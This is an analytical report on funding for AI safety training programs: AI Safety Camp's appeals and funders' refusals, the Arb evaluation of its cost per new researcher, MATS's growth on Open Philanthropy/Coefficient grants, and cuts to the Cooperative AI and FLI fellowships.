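The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) matched donations to AI Safety Camp one to one. Someone who gave $1,000 in February 2026, for example, would send the organizers a receipt and permission for SFF to get in touch. According to SFF's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*, an organization claims its matching money after each quarter ends by emailing copies of its donor acknowledgments, and SFF then checks that the donations are eligible. The matching $1,000 would therefore reach the camp in April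 at the earliest.

The organizers first tried to raise the $110,000 on Every.org, a donation website, where AI Safety Camp let donors of at least $5,000 choose which kind of project to support. This was a change of policy. When a reader suggested this under the previous appeal, an organizer replied that the camp had tended to avoid it because it could set people within the camp against each other. More than half of the organizers' time also went on communications and logistics for everyone, which is hard to divide between kinds of project.

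The new policy brought in some money. Two donors gave a total of $15,000 for projects on stopping or pausing AI, and a third gave $5,000 for any purpose. The drive had raised only this $20,000 when the organizers returned to Manifund. They planned to spend the matching money on the eleventh edition's stipends in low-income countries, team expenses and a $10,000 raise in salaries.

### The appeal for the twelfth edition

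That left $90,000 of the pledge to collect by 31 March 2026. Ellen set the new campaign's goal at that amount, which the match would have doubled to $180,000. The first $126,000 would cover the basic costs of the twelfth edition, including up to $1,000 per project for tools and compute. Anything above that would give the organizers some runway, and if they reached the full $180,000, they would look for another organizer.

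The basic cost had therefore tripled in a year, from about $40,000 in new money to $126,000. The organizers didn't explain the increase, but the earlier figure had relied on savings and on salaries of $30,500 each for a commitment of most of a year. The new figure is probably closer to what the camp costs when nobody works for very low pay.

The match meant that the camp would lose more money if the campaign missed its $20,000 minimum, because SFF matched donations, not pledges. Manifund would return the pledges, and the camp would have no receipts to send to SFF, so it would lose the match too.

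On 24 January nobody had pledged anything. Soon afterwards one donor gave $40,000, and four more gifts of $50, $90, $50 and $100 brought the total to $40,290. When AI Safety Camp repeated the appeal on the EA Forum, it said $50,000 was still available for matching, which is what remains of $90,000 after one gift of $40,000.

The Manifund campaign was worth about $80,000 with the match, a little under two-thirds of the basic cost. Unless other donors gave directly before 31 March, nearly $50,000 of SFF's pledge went unclaimed. The campaign also had the narrowest support of the three public appeals, since one person gave more than 99 percent of the money raised on Manifund. In early 2024 the camp could have lost either of its two largest donors and still reached its minimum, but in 2026 it could not have reached its minimum without its largest donor.

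The twelfth edition appears to be going ahead. Larkin's map of programs, updated on 4 November 2026, listed its team applications for that month. The camp usually opens these after the organizers have worked through the project proposals, which they consider their biggest bottleneck. If the camp keeps to its usual calendar, research leads will interview applicants in December and the projects will start in mid-January 2027.

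In November 2026, Ellen's Manifund account still held $13,021 of the three campaigns' donations. If three people shared the $126,000 budget, the balance would probably cover less than two months' pay for one organizer. At the $7,000 a month each that the organizers had asked for in 2023, it would cover less than one month's pay for two of them.

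## Did funders turn down AI Safety Camp because of its quality?

At least one funder did. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the camp for the LTFF, recommended against a grant because he thought its research leads had become much weaker than in earlier years. Open Philanthropy also turned the camp down, for reasons that are less clear. Money became scarce at about the same time, so the camp might have lost some funding even if it had been as good as ever.

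### Habryka's assessment

The EA Forum's entry *AI Safety Camp* cites four rounds of LTFF grants to the camp between April 2019 and May 2021. When the organizers applied again, for what Habryka thought was the 2023 edition, he looked mainly at the research leads and their teams, and almost none of them excited him. He considered funding only the teams he liked, but there were too few.

Habryka explained this in a comment that a reader copied into the discussion of AI Safety Camp's January 2024 appeal. He still thought the LTFF's earlier grants had been good. But the camp now depended more on its research leads, so he gave their quality more weight and would not assume that new editions would be as good as the old ones.

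Linsefors answered a year later, under the fundraiser for AI Safety Camp's eleventh edition, that this was one person's opinion. The camp accepts every project that meets a minimum standard, and she expects experts to dislike most of them but disagree about which are good. She also noticed that Habryka had changed his mind at the same time as AI safety funding dropped.

The refusal is hard to interpret because the LTFF raised its funding bar at the end of 2022. The camp could have lost its grant because it had got worse, because the bar had risen, or both. Habryka thought the leads were markedly worse, so he may well have refused at the old bar too, but he didn't say whether he would have.

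The camp's trouble with SFF may not be separate evidence. In December 2023 the organizers wrote that one person had evaluated their last applications to both SFF and the LTFF, and Ellen's later exchange with Habryka indicates that it was Habryka. In the same exchange, someone who had "made a different call" on the camp, presumably Habryka, agreed with one of its supporters that failing to get funding is only weak evidence against a project, because there are so few funders.

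### Prestige, papers and judgment

Thomas Kwa made the fullest public case against the camp, the day after the January 2024 appeal. He thought there was a more than 30 percent chance that funders had a good reason for refusing. Colleagues had told him that the camp used to be good, but he saw no particular reason to believe it still was.

Kwa argued that MATS had become more prestigious than the camp, and that other strong newcomers were going to Astra or straight to AI companies. Linsefors agreed that the camp's participants were weaker on average, but replied under the AI Safety Camp appeal that this was intentional, because the camp exists to give as many people as possible a chance to try the work. She argued that to think only programs like MATS are worth running, you'd have to believe both that only the top people matter and that selective programs never reject anyone worth accepting.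 She wasn't sure about the first claim but found the second absurd.

She also pointed out that some of the camp's participants later get into MATS. This shows that the camp admits people MATS later accepts, though some of them might have got in without the camp. Her point about access is harder to dispute, since people who can't leave a job for three months can still join a part-time program online.

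Kwa's evidence on papers was thin. All but two of the papers the camp listed dated from 2021 or earlier, and neither of the newer ones had appeared at a top conference. But Lucius Bushnaq replied that the list had only eight papers. Six came from the camp's first four years and two from the next two, so one more recent paper would have made the yearly rates equal. Linsefors thought papers were the wrong measure, because most of the camp's value comes from training people, and the list left out whatever alumni published later.

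Kwa also worried that Ellen couldn't tell good research from bad. Ellen had repeatedly shared an outside researcher's arguments that advanced AI can't be controlled, and some camp projects dealt directly with them. Kwa was 90 percent sure the arguments were crankery, but said he didn't mean his criticism as an attack on Ellen's character. Ellen replied that SFF had given the researcher $170,000 and that Anders Sandberg, an established academic, had spent six hours discussing the argument. Ellen also admitted that some of the posts were too unpolished to share.

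This may not have affected the camp much. Linsefors and Ellen chose projects separately, and most were in Linsefors's part of the program. Bushnaq remembered Ellen posting similar material during the sixth edition, but still thought that edition was fantastic. He said he might never have entered the field without it, and that four of the six people on his team at Apollo Research were camp alumni.

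Other alumni gave similar accounts. JJ Hepburn, who later worked at AI Safety Support, estimated that the camp got him into full-time work in the field at least 18 months sooner. He had attended the third edition, one of the two that Ellen considers the worst. Marcel Mir called the ninth edition, which came after the change Habryka disliked, his "gate into AI governance". These accounts are sincere, but they come from people who wanted the camp to survive, most of whom wrote them under an appeal for money. Linsefors mentioned one participant who regretted joining because they could have learned more elsewhere.

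### Reasons other than quality

A funder can also refuse a program that it thinks is good. Ellen believed that his public criticism of Open Philanthropy for supporting companies that build advanced AI had hurt the camp. "I can imagine they did not like that," he wrote, though he was guessing at their motives. He also said the camp had barely applied to Open Philanthropy because it didn't fit the funder's grant programs, which favored university courses and carefully selected young people.

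The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp later said that Ellen's involvement in protests against AI companies played no part in the team's decision. This was a reply to a different theory, that the protests had made the camp politically impossible to fund. It leaves open both Ellen's own theory and whether Open Philanthropy thought the camp was any good.

One organizer conceded that Ellen's image was making it harder to raise money. Some donors had given anonymously because they didn't want to be associated with the camp. Others disagreed with its aims. Manifund's Austin Chen gave a little for the eleventh edition but hesitated to give more, partly because he disliked the idea of campaigning to stop or pause AI. None of these concerns is about how well the camp trains people, and a donor who shares Ellen's views could count some of them in the camp's favor.

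### What Arb Research measured

The organizers paid Arb Research, a research firm, $10,000 to evaluate the camp. Both of Arb's directors were alumni of the camp, so Sam Holton, who had no connection with it, did the investigation. He and Yagudin, one of the directors, published the results in January 2024. The directors and the camp's organizers could comment on the report before publication. Ellen himself advised readers to take it "with a grain of salt".

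Arb surveyed participants from every edition and got 24 replies, about 10 percent. Since people with strong opinions are more likely to answer, Holton relied more on a second method. Arb looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth editions and compared their publications before and after the camp:

1. Arb found 21 people who had published nothing on AI or AI safety beforehand but at least one thing afterward. Papers from the camp project, or from work that followed directly from it, didn't count.
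2. Holton removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, since they might well have moved into AI safety anyway.
3. Eight people remained, or 7.9 percent, whose careers had plausibly turned toward AI safety after the camp.

A "new researcher" is therefore someone with little relevant background who published something and probably wouldn't have entered the field otherwise. The person doesn't need to have a job in AI safety, and Arb didn't assess how good the work was.

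Holton rounded the result to 5–10 percent and was 70 percent confident in that range. He then assumed 100 participants a year and a yearly budget of $60,000 to $300,000, based on what the organizers requested. The table shows the cost per new researcher at his rates and at two other rates.

| Participants who become new researchers | $60,000 budget | $300,000 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | $30,000 |
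| 7.9% (8 of 101) | $7,600 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 4% (half of the 8) | $15,000 | $76,000 |

The published estimate of $12,000–$30,000 combines the small budget in this table with the low rate, and the large budget with the high rate. This pairing would make sense if stipends and a third organizer doubled the share of participants who became researchers, but Arb had no evidence that they do. At the measured rate, the range is wider, from $7,600 to $38,000.

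The counterfactual is the weakest part of Arb's analysis. Arb had no comparison group, such as applicants the camp had narrowly rejected, so Holton had to judge from participants' records what they would have done without the camp. Almost everyone who applies is already interested in AI safety, so even a newcomer with no research experience might have entered the field another way. Excluding experienced participants doesn't correct for this.

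If only half of those counted would otherwise have stayed out of the field, every cost doubles. The published range becomes $24,000–$60,000, and the range at the measured rate roughly $15,000–$76,000. Holton estimated that the LTFF paid about $53,000 to support someone for a year of training and $80,000 for a year of research. Even at these doubled costs, the camp doesn't look expensive, unless the large budget brings no extra benefit.

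The survey gives a harsher lower limit. Four of the 24 respondents thought the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. If it wasn't pivotal for anyone who didn't reply, the rate would be 4 in 249, or 1.6 percent, and a new researcher would cost between about $37,000 and $187,000. That is surely too pessimistic, because it assumes that everyone for whom the camp was pivotal answered the survey.

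The estimated benefit also changes when it is measured in years of research instead of number of researchers. At $30,000 per new researcher and ten years of work from each, $1 million pays for about 333 years of research. A reader objected that a method from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, discounts future research by 20 percent a year and values an engineer at a tenth of a scientist. One evaluator redid the calculation and got about 75 years, and thought a three-year delay before newcomers start work would halve that figure.

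On the other hand, Arb gave the camp no credit for people who would have entered the field anyway, even if the camp led them to enter sooner. Kidd commented that this kind of acceleration is a large part of what MATS does. Arb's definition would exclude Hepburn's 18 months if he had already been heading for AI safety.

None of this answers Habryka's objection, because Arb tracked people from the fourth to sixth editions and the camp adopted its current research-lead format for the eighth. Habryka didn't object to the earlier camps, so he could accept every figure in the evaluation and still refuse the grant. Holton also gave a reason to refuse that is unrelated to the camp's quality: a funder short of money may do better to support established researchers than to train new ones it can't afford to employ.

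### Signs from the later editions

No comparable study covers the eighth edition onward. Linsefors cited two assessments that the camp hadn't commissioned (a survey about alignment resources and an essay called *Thoughts on AI Safety Camp*), but both predate the January 2024 dispute. She also expected a second Arb report with interviews of the most successful alumni, though the camp's next two appeals don't mention one.

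Ellen said he would be concerned if later editions led to relatively fewer papers, grants and jobs. According to the camp's own list from the end of 2024, projects from the first six editions went on to raise $459,000 in grants, those from the seventh $305,000, and those from the eighth $594,000.

The two later totals look like a rise rather than a decline, but each comes from a single project. The seventh edition's money went to the research on uncontrollable AI that Kwa had criticized. The eighth edition's money went to a project on policy for high-risk AI, which received $200,000 from Open Philanthropy and $184,000 from SFF. Open Philanthropy therefore paid for work that began at a camp it wouldn't fund. The typical project could still have been poor, as Habryka thought, and the policy project may have been one of the few he liked.

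More recent evaluators have been kinder to the camp. In 2025, only one of the three panels at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) backed it, and SFF calculated that the average evaluator would give it nothing. MATS had the same result. For 2026, SFF recommended $118,000 from Tallinn, including $28,000 in matching money, and $137,000 from Moskovitz. Together, these are about twice the basic budget for the camp's twelfth edition. Moskovitz's fortune is also behind Open Philanthropy, so the camp eventually got support from the same source through different evaluators.

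### Did refusals make the camp worse?

While deciding whether to donate to the eleventh edition, Chen noticed that Linsefors was taking a break from organizing. He wondered whether this might be a "vicious cycle" in which organizers leave for lack of money and funders then hold back because the organizers have left. Chen had raised this on Manifund by January 2025 and described his views as shallow.

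Linsefors said she was leaving because she was tired of organizing, which usually happens after she has run the same event a few times. Money may still have contributed. A year earlier she had expected to quit if the camp raised only its minimum, and both organizers were worn out from running operations without a coordinator. Chen's hesitation illustrates the other half of the cycle, though he had several reasons for giving only a little.

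Lack of money could also have lowered quality directly. The organizers wrote that they chose projects for the ninth edition less thoroughly because they were unpaid. They rejected a fifth of the proposals in Linsefors's part of the program and a third in Ellen's. For the eleventh edition, when the camp could pay its organizers again, Kralisch rejected 12 of 31 technical proposals, or 39 percent. He may have been stricter or received worse proposals, but the difference is what you'd expect if unpaid organizers had too little time. AI Safety Camp has since promised to examine the research assumptions behind proposals more rigorously.

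The order of events suggests that the cycle wasn't the original cause. If Habryka remembered the edition correctly, he was judging research leads whom the camp had recruited before it lost its coordinator in June 2023. The cycle also didn't continue, since SFF gave the camp more money after Linsefors left than it had the year before.

Two studies could provide better evidence. Holton suggested repeating his study on the eighth edition, whose participants have now had more than three years to publish. If far fewer of them became researchers than in the earlier editions, the decline probably began before the money ran out. Several evaluators could also rate old project proposals without knowing which year they came from. Lower ratings for the ninth edition, when the organizers were unpaid, followed by a recovery in the tenth and eleventh, would suggest that a shortage of money caused the decline.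 If the ratings fell with the eighth edition and stayed low after the organizers were paid again, Habryka was probably right about the research leads.

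## Why did MATS grow while other programs ran short?

MATS grew mainly because Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, paid for its first cohort and greatly increased its support afterward. MATS also ran short of money in the winter of 2023–24, but it only had to give up extra places, while AI Safety Camp nearly lost its organizers. Coefficient has not published its reasons for backing MATS so heavily, but the most likely one is that MATS put carefully selected newcomers under established researchers, which suited this funder from the start.

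### From 31 fellows to 120

MATS began as a project of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit. In November 2021 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $195,000 for a two-month program in which students would research alignment problems under a mentor. The first full-scale cohort came the next summer. MATS's *Summer 2022* lists 31 fellows and seven mentors from organizations such as OpenAI and the Alignment Research Center.

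| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Main grants from Open Philanthropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, winter 2021–22 | – | – | $195,000 |
| 2nd, summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | $1.01 million; $457,000 for a London extension |
| 3rd, winter 2022–23 | – | – | $3.59 million; $245,000 for a London extension |
| 4th, summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | $1.67 million |
| 5th, winter 2023–24 | – | – | $3.37 million, some of it probably for general running costs |
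| 6th and 7th, summer 2024 and winter 2024–25 | – | – | $5.76 million; $710,000 for an extension; $2.32 million for research costs |
| 8th, summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | $23.6 million over two years |
| 9th, winter 2026 | – | – | Same two-year grant |
| 10th, summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | Same two-year grant |
| 11th, autumn 2026 | – | – | Same two-year grant |

Open Philanthropy often split its support for a cohort among several organizations, so a single grant can understate the total. In 2022 it awarded about $5.05 million for MATS, and the April grant to BERI and the November grant to AI Safety Support make up only half of that. The rest went to Conjecture, an AI company, which received $457,380 in October for office space and operations in London, where some fellows would continue their research, and to BERI, which received another $2,047,268 in November for the third cohort.

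Open Philanthropy also made two separate awards in 2024 for the same two MATS cohorts, each to a different organization. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $2,381,609, awarded in May, and Open Philanthropy's *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* (2024) records $3,382,029, awarded in June. The two are easy to mistake for one award with a typing error, because their descriptions nearly match and the amounts differ by almost exactly $1 million. MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists payments from the funder of $3,000,000 in June 2024 and $382,029 in November, which add up to the larger award. Together, the two awards provided $5.76 million for the two cohorts.

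In May 2025 Open Philanthropy reportedly awarded MATS $23.6 million over two years. MATS's donation list supports this, because it includes a payment of $11,823,980 that July, about half the reported total.

### The shortage of 2023–24

In late 2023 MATS, which then had eight full-time staff, said it was funding constrained and tried to raise $1 million on Manifund. It raised about $290,000. MATS said on its Manifund page that Open Philanthropy had recently covered its running costs for 12 months, but not "the cost of running another cohort".

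AI Safety Camp had the opposite problem that winter, with money for stipends but none for its organizers. MATS could keep its team together and add scholars, as it then called its fellows, whenever donations allowed. Kidd reported that the donations paid for 8.5 extra scholars in the winter cohort, at $22,400 each. If that cohort was about as large as the previous one, the donations supported roughly one scholar in seven. By late 2024, Kidd credited Manifund donors with funding about 11 additional scholars in total.

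MATS had less money than it needed for its plans, which left some willing mentors unused, but this wasn't a bust. Open Philanthropy's grants in November 2023 were twice what it had given for the fourth cohort, though part of the money was for the following year's running costs.

The next spring, MATS again expected less funding than it wanted. It had 1,220 applicants for summer 2024 and hoped to announce more mentors once it confirmed more funding. It later reported that it needed no more money for that cohort, probably because of Open Philanthropy's awards in May and June.

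MATS's size made it harder to raise money from individuals. Neel Nanda, a mentor who thought his scholars had done excellent work, gave only a token amount because he considered MATS too large a funding opportunity for the community donation scheme he was using.

### A third cohort and a salaried program

In 2026 MATS went from two cohorts a year to three. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes that summer's cohort of 120 as the program's largest to date. For the autumn cohort, which ran from 28 September to 4 December, MATS added a track for people starting new organizations and another on biological risks from AI.

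In August 2026 MATS also began taking applications for the MATS Residency, a salaried program for experienced researchers. Residents will earn $155,000 to $285,000 a year, stay for 6 to 24 months and have no preset limit on compute. MATS will accept up to 30 a year, in three tracks:

- Bridge is for academics and other researchers moving into AI safety from related fields.
- Anchor offers two-year staff positions to people with an independent research agenda.
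- Incubation is for people starting a research agenda or an organization.

MATS plans to make its first Residency offers in late December 2026, and the first residents start early in 2027. Employing thirty residents for a full year would cost between $4.65 million and $8.55 million in salaries alone. The same money would pay for about 114 to 210 fellowship places at the $40,800 Kidd quoted for each additional fellow in 2025. The Residency may still be a good use of money if a shortage of senior researchers is holding the field back, but it means that a larger MATS budget won't all go to newcomers.

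The staff has grown too. MATS had 45 staff in May 2026 (MATS, *Head of People*, 2026) and plans to double in size by filling more than 40 full-time positions over the next year (MATS, *Recruiting Lead*).

### Why did Coefficient choose MATS?

MATS had no alumni in 2021, so its professional staff and placement record can't explain its first grant, but it could offer supervision by people already working in the field. Mentors also chose their own scholars, so a funder mainly had to trust MATS's choice of mentors. Habryka complained that AI Safety Camp's research leads, who do much of the same work as MATS's mentors, had become too weak.

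MATS has since increased its number of mentors much faster than its number of fellows, going from about four fellows per mentor in 2022 and 2023 to 1.2 in summer 2026. It has also been able to choose among mentors, since MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 115 applications from prospective mentors for a cohort that used 57. But a program doesn't need established mentors to win Coefficient's support, because Coefficient has also funded ARENA's engineering bootcamp.

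MATS also fitted the grant programs that Ellen had found unsuited to the camp, because it began as a selective program for students with a link to Stanford. Open Philanthropy could fund it from more than one part of its budget, making some grants under its work on the risks of advanced AI and others under its work to build the community of people who address catastrophic risks.

The two organizations have since grown closer. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists Max Nadeau, a program officer at Coefficient, and Ben Bateman, the chief of staff of its technical AI safety team, among the mentors of a MATS research group. Their mentoring can't explain grants made years earlier, and their team may not decide MATS's funding. It gives Coefficient's staff a much closer view of MATS than of most applicants, but they may find it harder to judge a program they help run.

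SFF's grants to the two programs suggest how much depended on Coefficient. In 2025 SFF recommended $200,000 for AI Safety Camp, and that July it paid MATS $289,000. The same year, Coefficient and Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Coefficient's money, gave MATS $20.0 million and the camp nothing. SFF's evaluators may have given MATS less because they knew Coefficient would fund it. Even so, funders in general didn't favor MATS by anything close to a hundred to one.

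An early relationship with the right funder probably mattered more than an early start. AI Safety Camp was more than three years older than MATS. But Open Philanthropy had already funded MATS twice by November 2022, when it paused most new grants and still gave MATS $3.59 million. The camp had no such history with the funder and failed to get emergency money. Each grant then helped MATS add staff, mentors and alumni, which strengthened its next application.

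### How much do the placements prove?

MATS's best-known figure is that 80 percent of the alumni who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security. MATS also says 10 percent have co-founded active organizations in the field. In a call for its ninth cohort, it reported more than 200 alumni at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. By late 2026, MATS put the share working on AI safety or security at 75 percent for alumni who finished before 2026. If the older group was still at 80 percent, the rate among those who finished in 2025 must have been below 75 percent. The 2025 alumni had had less time to find jobs, so a lower rate needn't mean that MATS had got worse.

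Placement rates are useful to funders, who can compare them from year to year and check where alumni work, but they don't show how many alumni would have entered the field without MATS. MATS made offers to only about 5.5 percent of applicants for summer 2026, so many of those who do well afterward were probably already strong candidates for AI safety jobs. When the acceptance rate was about 15 percent, Kidd acknowledged that many rejected applicants were very proficient researchers or engineers. He argued that they often couldn't find a better option than MATS, which is a reason to think the program helps. A study that followed applicants who narrowly missed a place could test this.

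MATS's 80 percent includes all alumni who now work in the field, even those who would have entered it anyway, so it also should not be compared with Holton's much lower figure for AI Safety Camp.

In a survey MATS ran in 2025, 32 of the 123 alumni who replied credited the program with improving their research or technical skills, the most common answer. Thirty mentioned a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These three benefits could help one good candidate get a job ahead of another without adding anyone to the field. The survey is a poor check on MATS's headline figure because satisfied alumni were more likely to reply and the published results are inconsistent. The table for individual cohorts puts 83 to 100 percent of respondents at AI safety organizations, while the summary gives "50–80%+".

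The placement record probably helped MATS win its larger grants, even though it doesn't establish the program's effect. In 2021, a funder could judge MATS only by its plan and mentors. In 2025, a funder considering $23.6 million could also look at several hundred alumni, many at organizations it already knew.

### What does a two-year grant allow?

When MATS depended on grants for one or two cohorts, the awards came close to the start of each program. Open Philanthropy awarded funding for the fourth cohort, a summer program, in June 2023, and for the fifth, a winter program, that November. MATS may have known informally before then, but it had difficulty confirming mentors for summer 2024, which suggests it didn't always know enough to plan. With two years of funding, it can promise mentors a place in the next cohort, offer staff permanent jobs and set dates for three cohorts a year.

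A longer grant also makes extensions easier. A fellow who started on 28 September 2026 and takes a 12-month extension will be with MATS until about December 2027. A funder that pays for one cohort at a time must either set aside a year of support for people MATS hasn't chosen yet or consider a second application later. Open Philanthropy considered a second application in October 2024. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records a $709,567 grant for up to 10 mentors and scholars to continue their research.

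Extensions are now much larger. MATS's *Extension Program Manager* puts recent extension cohorts at 70 to 80 fellows. At the autumn 2026 monthly rates of $7,680 per fellow for living costs and $8,000 per fellow for compute, a six-month extension for 75 fellows would cost up to $7.1 million. Putting 120 fellows through the main program would cost $4.9 million at Kidd's 2025 figure, which is less than the extension.

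The two-year grant therefore can't pay for everything MATS now plans. At that figure, three cohorts of 120 fellows would cost about $14.7 million a year, not counting extensions, residents and most of the staff, while the grant provides roughly $11.8 million a year. Other large payments brought MATS's cash donations for 2025 to $20.9 million, and it may have reserves or commitments that it hasn't made public.

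MATS's funding security is also running out. The two years that began with the May 2025 award end in May 2027, just before the summer cohort starts on 1 June. MATS will open applications for that cohort on 17 December 2026. Anyone who takes a two-year Anchor position early in 2027 would finish in 2029, after the funding period ends.

### What if Coefficient didn't renew the grant?

Neither Coefficient Giving nor MATS had publicly announced a renewal by early December 2026. MATS's donation list includes no cash gifts for 2026, not even the second half of the two-year grant, which was presumably due that summer. The list is probably out of date, so it's weak evidence either way. MATS is not preparing to shrink, since it has invited applications for jobs starting in January 2027 (*Research Manager*, 2026). Coefficient has said it is preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028, which makes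 a sudden withdrawal unlikely.

If Coefficient did withdraw, MATS couldn't easily replace the money. Coefficient and Good Ventures supplied 96 percent of MATS's cash donations in 2025. The other donors gave about $880,000, enough for 21 additional fellows at Kidd's figure but far too little to keep the organization running. MATS would have to use whatever reserves it had to keep its promises to extension fellows and residents, and it would probably cut new cohorts first.

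Without MATS and its cohorts of 120 fellows, the field would lose up to 360 full-time places a year. GovAI would have to more than quadruple its planned 2026 intake to replace them. The strongest would-be MATS fellows would mostly find places at LASR, ERA or Astra, displacing other applicants. So the people left without training would often be ones who had never applied to MATS.

The loss would be smaller if Coefficient moved the money to other programs, though those programs would need time to find mentors, staff and housing. A general fall in Coefficient's giving would be worse, because Coefficient also supports GovAI, LASR and ARENA, which might have to cut places in the same year.

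New donors could eventually make MATS less dependent on Coefficient. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects wealth from AI companies to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. The projection covers all causes and depends on Anthropic and OpenAI completing their planned stock market listings.

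## Which other programs closed, shrank or stopped paying stipends?

Students who join the Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship in 2027 will get no money for tuition or living costs, although the first fellows could get both. At least four other programs have closed or stopped taking applicants since late 2023: the Atlas Fellowship for high-school students, which closed that year, and three fellowships at the Future of Life Institute (FLI). Only Atlas cited money, and it also gave two other reasons. The Cooperative AI and FLI changes came in 2026, the best year for AI safety funding so far.

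| Program | Funder | Known intake | What changed | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | Cooperative AI Foundation | 16 for 2025; 14 for 2026 | No tuition or living stipends for 2027 | None |
| FLI technical PhD fellowship | FLI | 8 in 2022; 2 in 2025 | No applications in fall 2026 | Time to reassess |
| FLI US-China AI governance PhD fellowship | FLI | – | No applications in fall 2026 | Time to reassess |
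| FLI postdoctoral fellowship | FLI | – | No applications in fall 2026 | Time to reassess |
| Atlas Fellowship | Open Philanthropy; FTX Future Fund | 111 in 2022 | Closed in November 2023 | No funding for growth; weaker results than hoped; staff leaving for AI safety |

The four programs that changed in 2026 support university research, which takes years, while a MATS fellow's main program takes three months. A funder that pauses admissions to a PhD fellowship must still pay the people it admitted earlier, so the pause saves little at first.

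### The Cooperative AI fellowship

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), a British charity, supports research on how AI systems can cooperate with one another and with people. Its PhD fellowship has become less generous with each round.

| | 2025 round | 2026 round | 2027 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application deadline | 14 October 2024 | 16 November 2025 | 20 December 2026 |
| Applications | 177 | 240 | Still open |
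| Fellows | 16 | 14 | – |
| Fellows with living stipends | 8 | Probably 2 or 3 | 0 |
| Largest living stipend | $40,000 a year | $40,000 a year | – |
| Tuition | Covered if charged | Not covered | Not covered |
| Length of support | Renewable for the whole PhD | Up to 3 years | 1 year, renewable if funds allow |

In the first round, the Cooperative AI Foundation topped up each student's funding to as much as $40,000, so someone with a $25,000 university stipend could get another $15,000. Half of the 16 fellows received this money. The other half, whom the foundation called affiliates, received only the other benefits, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). That report gives 150 applications for the round, but *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* gives 177, which is probably right because the foundation later described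 240 applications as a 35 percent increase.

The Cooperative AI Foundation seems to have made most of its cut in stipends a year before it ended them. For the 2026 round, it promised living stipends only to "exceptional candidates", and the listing *PhD Fellowship, Cooperative AI (2026)* shows that the fellowship had already stopped covering tuition. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* describes the stipend recipients as the top 1 percent of applicants. One percent of 240 applicants is two or three people, compared with eight the year before.

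The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship 2027* offers each fellow $7,000 a year for conferences and compute, $600 for wellbeing and productivity, small equipment grants and invitations to events. This helps students whose universities already pay them a salary, but it isn't enough to live on. Asked whether it will cover tuition or living costs, the foundation answers "Not this year" without explaining why, which leaves open the possibility that stipends will return.

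The immediate saving is small. If the 2026 round had three scholars who each needed the full $40,000, their stipends came to $120,000 a year, about 5 percent of what the foundation spent in 2024. Going back to the more generous first round would cost up to $320,000 a year for eight scholars, plus tuition.

The Cooperative AI Foundation was also well off at the end of 2024, according to its last detailed accounts. It had reserves of £2.72 million, about 18 times the minimum it aims to hold, and had taken in £636,000 more than it spent that year. Its research grants program had received just over 350 applications and funded three, worth £657,000 in total, so the foundation was turning down work it could have paid for.

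Those accounts are now almost two years old. They also show that the foundation's main donor, Macroscopic Ventures, had committed $11.4 million over four years, of which $3.0 million arrived in 2024. Because the four years include 2024, the commitment can't run beyond 2027. A student who started in 2027 with a three-year stipend would need money until 2030, and the foundation may not know yet where that money would come from. It could therefore have plenty of money now and still be right not to promise stipends. The switch from three years of support to one fits this explanation, although the foundation hasn't offered it.

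A change of strategy is another possible explanation. When the Cooperative AI Foundation advertised for its first chief executive in spring 2026, it warned that its activities and research priorities "may need to evolve" (*Chief Executive Officer*). The new chief executive would also have to find a wider range of donors. The foundation appointed Brigit Goebelbecker, who was due to start in October, about two months before the fellowship's deadline (Fernández Ashman, 2026, *CAIF Appoints First CEO*). The foundation is also revising its research priorities in 2027. It might well avoid three-year promises until it has decided what to fund.

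The foundation still funds research. In June it joined Google DeepMind, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences and a British government research agency in offering up to $10 million for work on the safety of interacting AI agents. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*, the largest awards are worth up to $1 million each. That would cover as much as 25 years of full living stipends. The partners didn't publish how much each would contribute, so the foundation may not have been able to spend any of the money on students instead.

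The Cooperative AI Foundation has also continued to support training. Its blog describes a summer school in 2026 and a first fellowship in Africa, which ended that June. In 2025 the foundation paid for a track of up to six places at PIBBSS, a fellowship that brings researchers from other disciplines into AI safety. Courses and short fellowships end within months, so they don't commit the foundation to spending in 2029. Reluctance to make long commitments during a change of leadership seems a better explanation than a shortage of money in 2026, but the foundation's next accounts could change that.

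### The pause at the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has stopped taking applications for its technical PhD fellowship, its PhD fellowship on US-China AI governance and its postdoctoral fellowship. In the same notice for all three, FLI says it is "taking a pause to reflect on the program" and has no date for reopening.

The PhD fellowships were among the most generous ways into the field. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, a fellow in the United States, Britain or Canada received five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 annual stipend and a $10,000 research fund. The stipend and research fund totaled $210,000 per person. The institute also refunded short-listed candidates' application fees for up to five PhD programs.

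The technical fellowship had been shrinking for years before the pause. FLI lists eight winners in the class of 2022, three in 2023, and two each in 2024 and 2025. Excluding tuition, the amount it committed to each new class therefore fell from about $1.7 million to $420,000. Applications for the class of 2026 closed in November 2025, but the list doesn't include that class, so either FLI hasn't updated it or nobody won.

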